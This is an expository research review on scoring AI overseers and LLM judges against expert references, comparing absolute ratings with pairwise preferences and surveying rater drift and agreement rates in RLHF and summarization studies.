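# Absolute Quality Ratings and Pairwise Preferences as Expert References for Scoring AI Overseers

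## Two ways for experts to set the standard for an overseer

In AI safety research, an overseer is a person, an AI model or a team of both that judges the work of an AI system. Developers use these judgments to train systems and rely on them to stop bad work before anyone uses it, so they need a way to tell a good overseer from a poor one. This is simple when the work has a right answer. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) gave overseers 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models that careful human raters had labeled accurate or inaccurate. Crowd workers matched the label 75.1 percent of the time on average, and an AI fact-checker matched it 87.7 percent of the time. A team of the two, in which people judged the sentences the AI was unsure about, reached 89.3 percent. The researchers used single sentences instead of whole responses because good labels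 were easier to collect for sentences.

A legal memo or a market analysis has no answer key. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) places tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Writing a mathematical proof is crisp because anyone competent can verify success and experts reliably agree. Deciding what a research paper implies is fuzzy because nobody can fully specify what a good answer looks like and reasonable experts may differ. Spotting a bus in a photograph is also fuzzy, but people do it well. The worrying fuzzy tasks are those where people make systematic errors, and experts may make them too.

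Real-world results are a poor substitute for an answer key. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *JudgmentBench* that lawyers lose with strong briefs when the facts or the judge are against them. They also win with weak briefs when the law is plainly on their side. An overseer might therefore predict verdicts well from patterns in how judges rule, yet be poor at assessing briefs. For this reason, legal benchmarks have moved from multiple-choice questions and fixed labels toward assessment by lawyers, and other fields have made similar changes. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) collected tasks from 44 occupations, which take a professional seven hours on average, and had people from the same occupation compare the finished work without knowing who or what had produced it. One comparison took over an hour. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), AI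 agents tackled questions from unpublished papers, and the scientists who had written those papers reviewed the results.

Researchers can also create test cases with known answers. *Tampered ML* (2026) describes pairs of machine-learning research proposals that differ by one planted flaw, so the better proposal is known in advance. Leading AI models missed many of the flaws, and their answers changed with the order of the two proposals. *Tampered ML* describes its accuracy figures as optimistic because a real proposal may have several weaknesses that interact, and there is no untampered version to compare it with. For ordinary open-ended work, researchers have to score the overseer against an expert reference, which is a set of expert judgments.

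### Sandwiching

The best-known experimental design of this kind is sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). Researchers choose a fuzzy task at which an AI model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another, and they look for ways to help the weaker group reproduce the stronger group's judgments. In the medical version, people with no clinical training try to get sound health advice from a language model without consulting a clinician or the medical literature. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a protocol in which non-expert participants work with the model, and expert evaluators check how well the participants did only at the end of each cycle. The participants are in the position everyone will be in once AI systems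 outperform the best human specialists, except that experts can still catch the participants' mistakes.

In their own experiment, Bowman and colleagues used multiple-choice questions with an answer key instead of experts. On a set of exam questions, people working alone got 57.2 percent right, the best version of the model 65.6 percent, and people who could chat with the model 75.4 percent. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the data and suspect that participants may have answered what they already knew and deferred to the model on the rest, rather than overseeing it skillfully. An answer key shows which answers were right, but it can't distinguish between these two explanations.

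Open-ended sandwiching tasks have no answer key, so they need another reference for scoring. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026), simulated non-experts steered a model toward a requirements document for a website. The researchers broke each user's hidden intention into small requirements, and an AI judge counted how many the document met. With GPT-5 as the writer, the share of requirements met rose from 0.503 after ordinary conversation to 0.670 with a method that took users through a tree of small choices. A reference can be a checklist like this one or a judgment of which of two documents is better.

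### Ratings, rubric scores and preferences

An absolute rating is a score that an expert gives to one AI output on its own, usually on a Likert-style scale, which has a few ordered steps, such as 1 to 7. A rubric score is also absolute, but the expert reaches it by adding up points for a list of criteria. *PLawBench* (2026), a test of legal practice, reports the points earned divided by the points available. The rubrics that Yang and colleagues used also deduct points for invented or irrelevant material.

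A pairwise preference is a judgment of which of two outputs for the same task is better. AI developers know this form mainly from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare a model's outputs, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

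Each kind of reference has its own natural measure of an overseer. With ratings, researchers can use the mean absolute error. If the experts give output i the rating eᵢ and the overseer gives it sᵢ, then over n outputs

mean absolute error = (|s₁ − e₁| + |s₂ − e₂| + … + |sₙ − eₙ|) / n.

When experts give preferences, researchers can score the overseer by pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs that it orders as the experts do. A set of n outputs for one task contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and the overseer gets a pair right when the difference between its scores, sᵢ − sⱼ, has the same sign as the experts' difference, eᵢ − eⱼ. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) defines agreement this way, counting only pairs that neither side ties.

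Patwardhan and colleagues, for instance, scored an automated grader by how often it agreed with professionals' comparisons. It agreed 66 percent of the time, only five points below the professionals' 71 percent agreement with each other.

### What converts into what

Ratings imply preferences. An expert who rates one memo 6.0 and another 5.5 has ranked the first above the second. A researcher can therefore order any two rated memos without asking the expert again, unless the two ratings are equal.

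The preferences implied by ratings do not always match the ones people would state. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had annotators rate each of two responses on a five-point scale and then choose between them. The gap in helpfulness ratings correlated closely with the strength of the preference (0.90). Yet annotators consistently favored one response in 45.5 percent of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, because the scale was too coarse to record the difference they saw.

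Expert preferences do not determine ratings. Suppose experts prefer output A to B, B to C and C to D. Ratings of 6.0, 5.5, 2.0 and 1.5 would fit these preferences. So would 7.0, 6.5, 6.0 and 5.5, where all four outputs are good, or 2.5, 2.0, 1.5 and 1.0, where all four are bad. Any ratings in the same order imply the same preferences. With many comparisons, researchers can estimate how far apart the outputs are in quality, but not where they fall on the rating scale.

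### One set of outputs, two verdicts

This loss of information can determine which of two overseers looks better. In an invented example, four outputs for the same task are rated on a scale of 1 to 7, and the experts consider two of them good and two bad.

| Output | Experts | Overseer X | Overseer Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| B | 5.5 | 6.5 | 6.0 |
| C | 2.0 | 6.0 | 1.5 |
| D | 1.5 | 5.5 | 2.0 |

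The four ratings yield six expert preferences. Overseer X orders all six pairs correctly. Overseer Y puts B above A and D above C, so it scores 4 of 6. Measured against the ratings, X is one point too high on A and B and four points too high on C and D, a mean absolute error of 2.5. Y is off by half a point on every item, so its mean absolute error is 0.5. X is the better overseer by a wide margin when scored against the preferences, but Y is better when scored against the ratings, even though both references come from the same experts looking at the same work.

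X is inaccurate partly because it is lenient. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) defines a judge's offset as its average rating minus the average expert label. X has an offset of +2.5, and Y has an offset of zero. Subtracting 2.5 points from each of X's ratings would still leave an error of 1.5, because X also compresses the scale. The experts rate B and C 3.5 points apart, while X rates them half a point apart. Real AI judges can be lenient in a similar way. Those in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) overrated poor search results but seldom picked the worse of two, though they often called a tie.

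Y orders the four pairs with a wide gap correctly, and both of its mistakes are on pairs that the experts separate by only half a point. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue that such close pairs dominate the usual measures of pairwise agreement even though errors on them do little damage to an overall ranking. Whether the close pairs matter depends on the overseer's task. If Y picks one output from all four, it takes B, rated 5.5, instead of A, rated 6.0. A random pick would average 3.75, so Y still gets 78 percent of the possible gain over chance. If Y has to choose only between A and B, it picks the worse output, while a coin toss would be right half the time.

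Correlation, another common measure, does not settle the matter. *PLawBench* chose its AI judge by how well the judge's scores correlated with those of three legal experts, using both Pearson's coefficient, which compares the scores themselves, and Spearman's, which compares only their ranks. Here Pearson's coefficient is higher for Y (0.97, against 0.94 for X), but Spearman's is higher for X (1.0, against 0.6 for Y).

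### What a reference has to do

A reference should be repeatable, so that the standard comes out much the same if the same experts judge the work again or equally qualified ones take their place. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, checked this before they scored any AI judge. Their experts rated the neutrality of AI answers about the news and reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. When experts kept disagreeing, the team revised the definitions. If the disagreement was about more than wording, a larger group decided, by majority vote if necessary. A vote always produces a label, even for cases on which the profession is divided.

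Pooling several experts' ratings makes a reference steadier, but it can also skew comparisons between an AI judge and humans. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) explains that researchers often score the AI against the pooled label but score each human against another individual's noisy rating, which gives the AI the easier target. One remedy in that study is to hold out each human in turn and score them against the pooled ratings of the rest.

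An expert reference must track quality, and agreement among experts does not show that it does, because they may all be responding to length or polish. Ratings and preferences cannot simply be used to validate each other either, since, as Yang and colleagues observe, each method defines quality and no ground truth exists independent of both. One solution is to construct outputs whose order of quality is fixed beforehand, though *Tampered ML* acknowledges that this makes them less realistic.

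Some overseers have to choose among candidate responses. Landesberg tested an AI judge whose scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference over 5,000 prompts, a figure that many teams would accept. When the judge had to pick the best of four responses to the same prompt, it captured only 21.0 percent of the gain that perfect choices would have brought. Much of the correlation came from recognizing which prompts had drawn only weak responses, which doesn't help in choosing between responses to the same prompt.

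Other overseers have to decide whether an output is good enough to use. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) discusses two tasks of this kind: filtering outputs one by one, and estimating what share of them has some property. Both depend on comparing each output with a cutoff. If the acceptance threshold, the quality an output must reach before a judge calls it acceptable, is 4 on the seven-point scale, Y accepts A and B and rejects C and D, as the experts would. X accepts all four, so it would report that every output is fit for use when only half are. If the experts had supplied only preferences, X would still have received a perfect score. Guerdan and colleagues also found that the way raters give their answers can change which AI judge comes out best.

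## How experts' absolute ratings shift between people and over time

An acceptance threshold of 4 on a seven-point scale works only if a 4 means the same thing to every expert and keeps that meaning over time. To rate a single memo, an expert has to recall a standard for good memos, compare the memo with it and choose a number. Two experts can differ at any of these steps, and so can the same expert on different days.

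### Where the standard comes from

People can tell two things apart far more reliably than they can label one of them on its own. *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment* (Stewart, Brown and Chater, 2005) reviews experiments in which participants hear one tone at a time and give its place in a series, from softest to loudest. Their answers convey only about two bits of information, equivalent to labeling four tones without error, even when they can easily tell neighboring tones apart as a pair. Spacing the tones further apart barely helps. Participants' answers also lean toward the previous tone and away from earlier ones.

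Stewart and colleagues concluded that people in these experiments judge how far each new tone is from the last one and work out the answer from that difference, without consulting a long-term memory of loudness. Psychologists still dispute this explanation. Critics objected in 2007 that the model could not predict the improvement in accuracy after a large jump between tones without failing to predict other effects. Stewart replied in *Absolute Identification Is Relative* that the model does predict the improvement but underestimates its size. *Relative judgement is relatively difficult* later reported experimental evidence against the model. Memos also differ from tones in that they vary in many ways at once, and nobody tells the expert the right answer after each rating. The two-bit limit may not apply to expert ratings, but the influence of recent items probably does.

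Two older theories describe that pull. In Harry Helson's adaptation-level theory, the standard is an average of everything a person has experienced of that kind, and a judgment depends on how far the new item lies above or below it. Allen Parducci's range-frequency theory uses two other facts about the surrounding items: how far the new item lies between the worst and the best, and how many items it beats. For an item of quality q among n items, with the worst ranked 1 and w the weight on the range,

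position on the scale = w × (q − worst)/(best − worst) + (1 − w) × (rank − 1)/(n − 1).

Suppose an expert rates a memo of quality 5 in a batch whose other memos have qualities 1, 2, 3 and 9. The memo is halfway between the worst and the best, and fourth from the bottom of five. Weighting its range position (0.5) and its rank position (0.75) equally gives 0.625, or 4.75 on a scale of 1 to 7. In a batch with memos of qualities 1, 7, 8 and 9, the same memo is still halfway along the range but second from the bottom, so its rating drops to 3.25. Helson's theory also predicts a lower rating in the second batch, because the memo is one point above the first batch's average and one point below the second's.

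These effects are easy to reproduce with simple material. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, a 2025 conference abstract, describes two experiments in which showing blue more or less often changed which colors people called blue. The mix of colors also changed how similar the colors seemed to people in a task without naming, so context can affect relative judgments as well.

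### Rising standards on Chatbot Arena

If the standard follows experience, people who use better and better AI systems should become harder to please. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, tested this with votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors write a prompt and read answers from two anonymous AI models. A visitor can vote for either answer, for a tie or for "both are bad", an outside option that lets the judge reject both answers. The researchers analyzed 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions had not changed, either because they were dated versions that companies promise not to alter or because they had fixed, downloadable weights.

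Their model of a vote has three quantities: the quality the voter sees in each answer, q₁ and q₂, and the voter's acceptance threshold, r. The voter chooses "both are bad" when

max(q₁, q₂) < r,

and a voter who picks a winner picks the answer with the higher q. A rise in r therefore produces more rejections without changing which answer looks better.

The votes fit this pattern. When the same two unchanged models were compared, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against a mean of 17.1 percent. Fourteen pairs drew at least fifty votes in each of two periods, May to October 2023 and February to August 2024. The share rose in every pair, and across all fourteen it went from 15.5 to 23.3 percent. The share of votes for a winner fell correspondingly, while the share of ties held steady.

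Voters who did pick a winner kept picking the stronger model about two-thirds of the time. In 2024, which accounts for 92 percent of the votes, that share showed no trend (0.00 points a month, standard error 0.13), while "both are bad" rose by about 14 points. In 2023, the stronger model's share fell by as much as 9.4 points in the first months, when there were few votes and a small set of early models, and it recovered only partly.

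Harder prompts, changes to the website, or changes in how companies ran the models could also produce this rise in rejections. The trend stayed near 1.6 points a month when Chen and colleagues controlled for the language, content and difficulty of the prompts. It was 1.30 points a month on easy English prompts. It also appeared among models whose answers stayed stable in length, and within the periods between changes to the voting page. It ranged from 0.97 to 2.61 points a month across 28 versions of the analysis.

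Individual voters became harsher over time. Among those whose votes spanned at least a month, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 points a month when each voter was compared only with their own earlier votes. It rose by 2.30 points when the same voter judged the same pair again, though that figure comes from only 11,642 votes. The site identified voters by network address, so one "voter" may sometimes be several people. Each month's newcomers were also 1.25 points more likely than the previous month's to reject the same pair on their first recorded vote. Seeing a strong model in one round did not make voters harsher in the next, so their standards seem to change slowly.

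Across the whole site, 19.4 percent of votes were "both are bad" in May 2023 and 20.6 percent in August 2024, yet a typical model from the end of the period would be expected to score about 78 percent against one from the beginning. Helson's theory predicts that standards will rise with quality in this way. The data are not enough to confirm that better AI caused such a rise, because the models' average quality increased at a nearly constant rate, so its effect can't be separated from that of anything else that grew over those months.

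Because nearly all the models shared the drift, the researchers could remove most of it. For each of eighteen frequently judged models, they estimated how much harsher voters had become each month, using only pairs that did not include that model. They then subtracted this estimate from the verdicts on the model's own pairs. The average trend fell from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month, and the number of models that appeared to be getting significantly worse fell from seventeen to three.

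"Both are bad" is a yes-or-no absolute judgment, and the voters were members of the public. An expert's rating from 1 to 7 has six thresholds rather than one, and it is unclear whether all six would rise together. The data end in August 2024, and AI has improved a great deal since then, so standards may have kept rising or leveled off.

### Judging the same output twice

An expert whose standard stays the same may still rate an output differently the second time because they notice something new. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one annotator rated a set of images again after six months. The two rounds agreed moderately, with a weighted kappa of 0.54 (1 would be perfect). The annotator lowered several high ratings because they now noticed flaws, such as a cane used in the wrong way. On Arena, closer scrutiny and a higher threshold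 would lead to the same vote, so Chen and colleagues could not distinguish between them.

Perception also fluctuates for no particular reason. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Louis Thurstone described how a person judging handwriting in a generous mood sees a little more excellence than usual in every specimen. Comparing two specimens removes this shared increase. If the perceived quality of each specimen varies with standard deviation σ, and the two fluctuations have correlation r, the difference between them has variance 2σ²(1 − r). When r is 1, the fluctuations cancel completely. When r is 0, the difference has a standard deviation of 1.41σ, which is larger than that of a single rating. Thurstone considered it safe to assume that r is zero for complex specimens such as handwriting, where a fine specimen makes its neighbor look only slightly worse. Pairwise preferences are therefore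 protected against shifts that affect both outputs, but not especially against independent noise.

*Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025) provides the best measurement of this noise among experts. In the study, 63 researchers at Duke University rated a human-written research idea from 0 to 10, then rated it again after a median of 23 days without having been told that it would return. The average rating rose by 0.44 points, but this change was not statistically significant. The intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement that is 1 when the two sets of ratings match exactly, was only 0.586. The typical random error in one rating was about 1.6 points, so a single researcher's rating had to change by more than 4.4 points to be good evidence of a real change of mind. The weight researchers gave to qualities such as originality and clarity did not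 change significantly.

Judgments of similarity can be much steadier. When annotators in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) re-rated the similarity of two AI responses after a long delay, their ratings changed by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average on a five-point scale. They could always see both responses, which may have helped.

Other ratings may not reflect a real opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, reanalyzed two datasets of human feedback in which one person had scored the same or similar material more than once. In PRISM, a collection of scored AI conversations, 136 of 683 near-identical pairs received scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" three times, at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 44 inconsistent cases with identical content and judged that the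 annotator had no real opinion in 25 of them. They selected these cases because the scores conflicted, so the cases show how far a rating can move but not how often it does.

In PluriHarms, the second dataset, annotators rated how harmful prompts were. When two prompts said the same thing in different words, 16.7 percent of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls 100 in one wording and 0 in another. Specialists grading work in their own field may well be more consistent, since they are more likely to have settled views about it.

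### Choosing a number

Two experts can agree on a memo's merits and still give it different ratings. An Italian annotator in *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (2026) never awarded five stars, even to descriptions written by people, but was consistent, with a kappa of 0.72 on repeated ratings. *VetScore* (2026) found a similar pattern among veterinary students and practitioners who rated the potential harm of claims about animal health. Their cutoffs between one rating and the next differed substantially but systematically.

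Differences in reviewers' severity can be large enough to hide real changes in an AI system. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied 2,611 interviews that an AI agent conducted and reviewers scored with a rubric. Two reviewers of the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations, even though the rubric added up points for listed criteria. After adjustment for reviewer, the agent's scores improved by 0.53 standard deviations between March and August 2026, but a change in the mix of reviewers had flattened this trend in the raw scores.

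Generous raters can also leave no room at the top of the scale. If an expert gives 7 to every good memo, an even better one cannot score higher. Raters can give two items the same score even when they prefer one, as Wang and colleagues' annotators did. The meaning of a high score can change as more people award it. Chen and colleagues cite an online labor market where average feedback scores rose sharply without a matching rise in quality, the reverse of the drift on Arena.

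The range of the scale matters too. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had twelve graduate students and six AI models score 150 items from six benchmarks on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. All raters could use fractions, so the shorter scales were no coarser than the long one. They compared the average human score with the average AI score, using an intraclass correlation that also penalizes constant offsets.

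| Scale | Reliability of the human panel | Agreement between humans and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.957 | 0.853 |
| 0–10 | 0.941 | 0.805 |
| 0–100 | 0.953 | 0.840 |

The 0–5 scale gave the best agreement overall and on four of the six benchmarks, while 0–10 was best on MT-Bench, which consists of open-ended questions. The scale also affected which AI judge agreed more closely with the humans. DeepSeek was ahead of Mistral on the 0–5 scale (0.696 against 0.596) but slightly behind on 0–100 (0.624 against 0.643). With only 25 items per benchmark and graduate students as raters, these results are weak support for any particular scale, but better evidence that results from different scales are not interchangeable.

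The high reliability figures are for the average of twelve people's ratings. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the panel's reliability of 0.957 implies about 0.65 for one rater, and its reliability of 0.899 on MT-Bench implies about 0.43. An expert reference built from a single rating per output would therefore be much less reliable than the panel's average.

### What drift does to an overseer's score

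Suppose experts rated four memos 6, 5, 4 and 3 last year, and developers calibrated an overseer to give the same ratings. This year the experts are one point harsher and rate the same memos 5, 4, 3 and 2. The unchanged overseer now looks lenient, with an offset of +1 and a mean absolute error of 1. With an acceptance threshold of 4, it accepts three memos where the experts accept two. A rival overseer that rated every memo one point too low last year now appears perfect. Pairwise accuracy is 100 percent for both overseers in both years.

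Drift can also make a system look better than it is. After the first round of their study, Zhang, Wang and Chen tuned an AI evaluator to the researchers' ratings and used it to select the AI-generated ideas for the second round. The new ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the old ones. When the team subtracted each person's change in rating for the repeated human-written idea, the gain became a loss of 0.16 points, with a 95 percent interval from −0.77 to 0.45. The raw gain was therefore poor evidence of improvement, but the interval still includes a real gain of 0.29, so the study leaves open whether the tuning worked.

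A simple way to think about the problem is to write each rating as

rating = quality + offset + random error.

The offset is the same for every output that an expert rates in a given period, so collecting more ratings from that expert does not reduce it. Researchers can measure it with anchors, which are items of fixed quality that the expert rates again in each period. They estimate the drift as the average change in the anchors' ratings and subtract it from the expert's other ratings. On Arena, the unchanged models served as anchors. One anchor per person is too few. With a random error of 1.6 points, the estimated drift for one expert would have a standard error of about 2.2 points with one anchor and about 0.45 with 25.

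When several experts have rated some of the same outputs, a statistical model can estimate how severe each one is. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies a many-facet Rasch model to ratings of summaries:

log[P(c + 1)/P(c)] = θ − ρ − δ − τ_c.

The left side is the log-odds of a rating of c + 1 rather than c. θ is the quality of the summary, ρ is the severity of the rater, δ is how hard it is to score well on the aspect being rated, and τ_c is the difficulty of moving up from c to c + 1. A single ρ cannot describe someone who uses most of the scale normally but never awards the top mark, which is why *VetScore* gave each annotator separate cutoffs. Severity may also change during a project, and *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) notes that test administrators have to monitor raters for this.

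Random error can instead be reduced by averaging more ratings. If errors are independent, averaging m ratings divides the typical error by √m, so an error of 1.6 points falls to 0.8 with four ratings and 0.4 with sixteen. Without averaging, noise makes every overseer look worse. At a reliability of 0.59, even an overseer whose scores matched the true quality of each output would correlate at no more than about 0.77 (the square root of 0.59) with a single set of ratings.

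Inconsistent annotators can also rate systematically higher or lower than consistent ones. In PluriHarms, the more inconsistent annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average, and removing them reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of the prompts. The scale's upper limit may explain part of this difference, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Whatever the cause, collecting more ratings from the same annotators would not have brought the overall average into line with the consistent annotators' average.

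Researchers also have to decide whether to remove a given drift. If experts have become harsher because they now notice real errors, subtracting the change would bring back the mistakes they used to make. If clients have come to expect more, last year's standard is out of date, and an overseer that still applies it is too lenient. Chen and colleagues recommend reporting scores against both a fixed standard and the current one.

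## Reliability evidence from summarization and RLHF studies

Drifting standards were one reason AI developers came to train language models on comparisons instead of ratings. In an early experiment at OpenAI, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, 2019) trained GPT-2 to continue stories in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style and to summarize Reddit posts and news articles. Paid labelers judged the outputs, and a reward model learned from their judgments.

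### Why preference training settled on comparisons

In an early version of the experiment, labelers rated each output from 1 to 10. A rating can carry more information than a choice, but the ratings were hard to use. They drifted during training as labelers adjusted to the model's changing outputs. Good labelers often ranked outputs similarly but used different numbers, so the researchers had to rescale their ratings. When most ratings were 7s and 8s, a careless labeler could pass the quality checks with a simple strategy. Labelers also struggled to make fine distinctions consistently with numbers. Tests on artificial tasks suggested that comparisons were almost as useful for training as ratings. The researchers switched to showing four outputs at once and asking for the best one, which also saved reading time because labelers read each prompt once for four outputs.

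Some of these reasons have more to do with managing a large workforce than with reliability, and the team gave no agreement figures for the ratings it abandoned. Earlier evidence from machine translation did not favor comparisons. *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (2018) found that five-point ratings and pairwise preferences were about equally reliable, and that a model learned more easily from the ratings. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) gives a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.51 for ratings and 0.39 for preferences. Both figures come from cleaned data. Removing inconsistent raters worked best for the ratings, while removing translations on which raters were divided worked best for the preferences.

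### How often people agree on the better output

Two people who each pick one of four outputs at random will agree 25 percent of the time. On a sample of the labelers' questions, Ziegler and colleagues found that an author and a labeler agreed 44 percent of the time about the most cheerful continuation and 38 percent of the time about the best Reddit summary. Two authors agreed 62 and 61 percent of the time. (The main text gives 38 and 46 percent for authors and labelers, but the more detailed appendix assigns those figures to pairs of labelers.)

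The gap between authors and labelers affected what the model learned. Labelers preferred its Reddit summaries to human-written ones 96 percent of the time, although 71 percent of its sentences were copied whole from the posts. The researchers suspected that many labelers were mainly checking whether the text was copied, a quick way to confirm that a summary is accurate.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) supervised their labelers much more closely. The researchers trained labelers on shared examples, answered their questions in a chat room, kept those who agreed with the researchers often enough and dismissed the weakest. Before comparing two summaries, a labeler wrote down what each seemed to mean without having seen the original post. The labeler then used a nine-point scale to indicate which summary was better and how confident they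 were.

When choosing between two summaries, labelers agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time (standard error 2 points), and researchers agreed with each other 73 percent of the time (standard error 4 points). Chance agreement would be 50 percent. Both agreement rates exclude comparisons on which either person was indifferent. Given the standard errors, the difference between the rates is too small to show that labelers agreed with researchers more often than researchers agreed with each other. The researchers had also selected labelers for agreeing with them.

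Agreement between researchers ranged from about 65 percent on the hardest pairs, two varied samples from the same trained model, to about 80 percent on the easiest, which paired a sample from a weaker model with a human-written summary. Agreement reached about 95 percent when the researchers had discussed the comparisons. Discussion can correct oversights, but it also lets one person persuade another, so the 95 percent figure doesn't measure how often two independent experts would agree.

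Combining labels also raised agreement with researchers, from 72 percent for one labeler to 77 percent for the majority choice of three. This is close to the figure of about 78 percent that would be expected if all pairs were equally hard and labelers made independent mistakes.

Preferences can also drift. To check for this, Stiennon and colleagues included comparisons between the same baseline model and the human-written summaries in most batches of work. The baseline's win rate stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the labelers' criteria did too.

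The team trained the reward model on comparisons, but also collected separate seven-point ratings that helped them understand how the finished models differed. Labelers rated coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality, using written descriptions of what deserved a 1, a 4 or a 7. A summary containing any statement not found in the post could score no higher than 5 for accuracy. Unlike a win rate alone, these ratings showed that the largest model trained on human feedback received a perfect overall score 45 percent of the time, against 23 percent for the human-written summaries, and that its biggest advantage over models trained without feedback was in coverage.

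*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* is one of two 2022 papers that extended the method from summaries to general assistants. It describes InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Labelers ranked four to nine outputs per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs, and separately rated each output's overall quality from 1 to 7. The labelers who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6 percent of the time. A second group, hired by OpenAI without a screening test, agreed 77.3 percent of the time.

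For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's researchers chose crowd workers for the quality of their writing and conversation, not for how often they agreed with the researchers. They later found that the workers agreed with them only about 63 percent of the time. The researchers had told workers that lying isn't helpful but did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and workers often preferred responses with web addresses that didn't work.

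The table puts these results on a common footing by subtracting chance agreement and dividing by the most that anyone could gain over chance:

adjusted agreement = (agreement − chance) / (1 − chance).

| Study | Who judged | Agreement | Chance | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, cheerful stories | Author and labeler | 44% | 25% | 0.25 |
| Ziegler and colleagues, Reddit summaries | Author and labeler | 38% | 25% | 0.17 |
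| Ziegler and colleagues, Reddit summaries | Two authors | 61% | 25% | 0.48 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Researcher and labeler | 77% | 50% | 0.54 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Two researchers | 73% | 50% | 0.46 |
| InstructGPT | Two training labelers | 72.6% | 50% | 0.45 |
| InstructGPT | Two labelers from the second group | 77.3% | 50% | 0.55 |
| Anthropic's assistant | Researcher and crowd worker | 63% | 50% | 0.26 |

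Adjusted for chance, agreement among OpenAI researchers was about the same in 2019 and 2020, while agreement between labelers and researchers changed much more. The adjustment is only rough because picking the best of four is a different task from picking the better of two.

Anthropic's training worked despite low agreement. Crowd workers preferred the final model's responses to those of professional writers about 57 percent of the time, though the model had been trained on the preferences of the same kind of judges. A reward model can learn from tens of thousands of noisy comparisons because many errors cancel out. Noise in the reference has a more visible effect when researchers score an overseer. If two experts agree on 73 percent of pairs and their errors are independent, an overseer that always picked the truly better output would match one expert's choices at most 84 percent of the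 time.

### Why agreement depends on the pairs

These percentages say as much about the outputs as about the judges. Suppose the difference in quality between two outputs is d, and each judge sees that difference with an independent random error of standard deviation s. A judge picks the better output with probability p = Φ(d/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

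agreement = p² + (1 − p)².

The same two judges would agree on 57 percent of pairs when the difference in quality is half the typical error, 73 percent when the two are equal, and 96 percent when the difference is twice the typical error. The difference would have to grow by only about 60 percent to raise agreement from 65 to 80 percent, the levels for the hardest and easiest pairs in the study by Stiennon and colleagues.

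In the same dataset, Gooding and Mansoor's *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) found that labelers split 11 to 11 over two similar summaries of a question about a road trip, but all 22 chose the same summary in another pair, where the losing version was muddled. Agreement also varies by type of task. In *HREF* (2024), a benchmark for following instructions, human agreement averaged 67.0 percent but ranged from 59.5 to 74.3 percent across eleven task categories, even though all sixteen annotators had passed the same test.

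Researchers could raise agreement by choosing easier pairs, but this may not improve the reference. Gooding and Mansoor trained reward models on four sets of 2,000 comparisons. The model trained on the pairs with the lowest agreement was clearly the worst at predicting preferences. The model trained on a mixture of agreement levels was the best, ahead of the one trained only on the pairs with the highest agreement. Scores from the high-agreement model also tracked expert ratings of factual consistency best, while scores from the mixed model tracked coherence and relevance best. An expert reference containing only pairs on which everyone agrees may reward overseers for noticing obvious errors and hardly test their judgment of anything subtler.

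### Percentages, correlations and alpha

An agreement rate of 73 percent sounds better than a correlation of 0.66, but the two can describe the same judges. If two people's scores follow a bell curve and correlate at r, they will put two randomly chosen outputs in the same order with probability

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

A correlation of 0.66 corresponds to 73 percent pairwise agreement, and a correlation of 0.40 corresponds to 63 percent. This conversion holds only for randomly chosen pairs. If researchers choose pairs that are close in quality, agreement falls even when the judges are the same.

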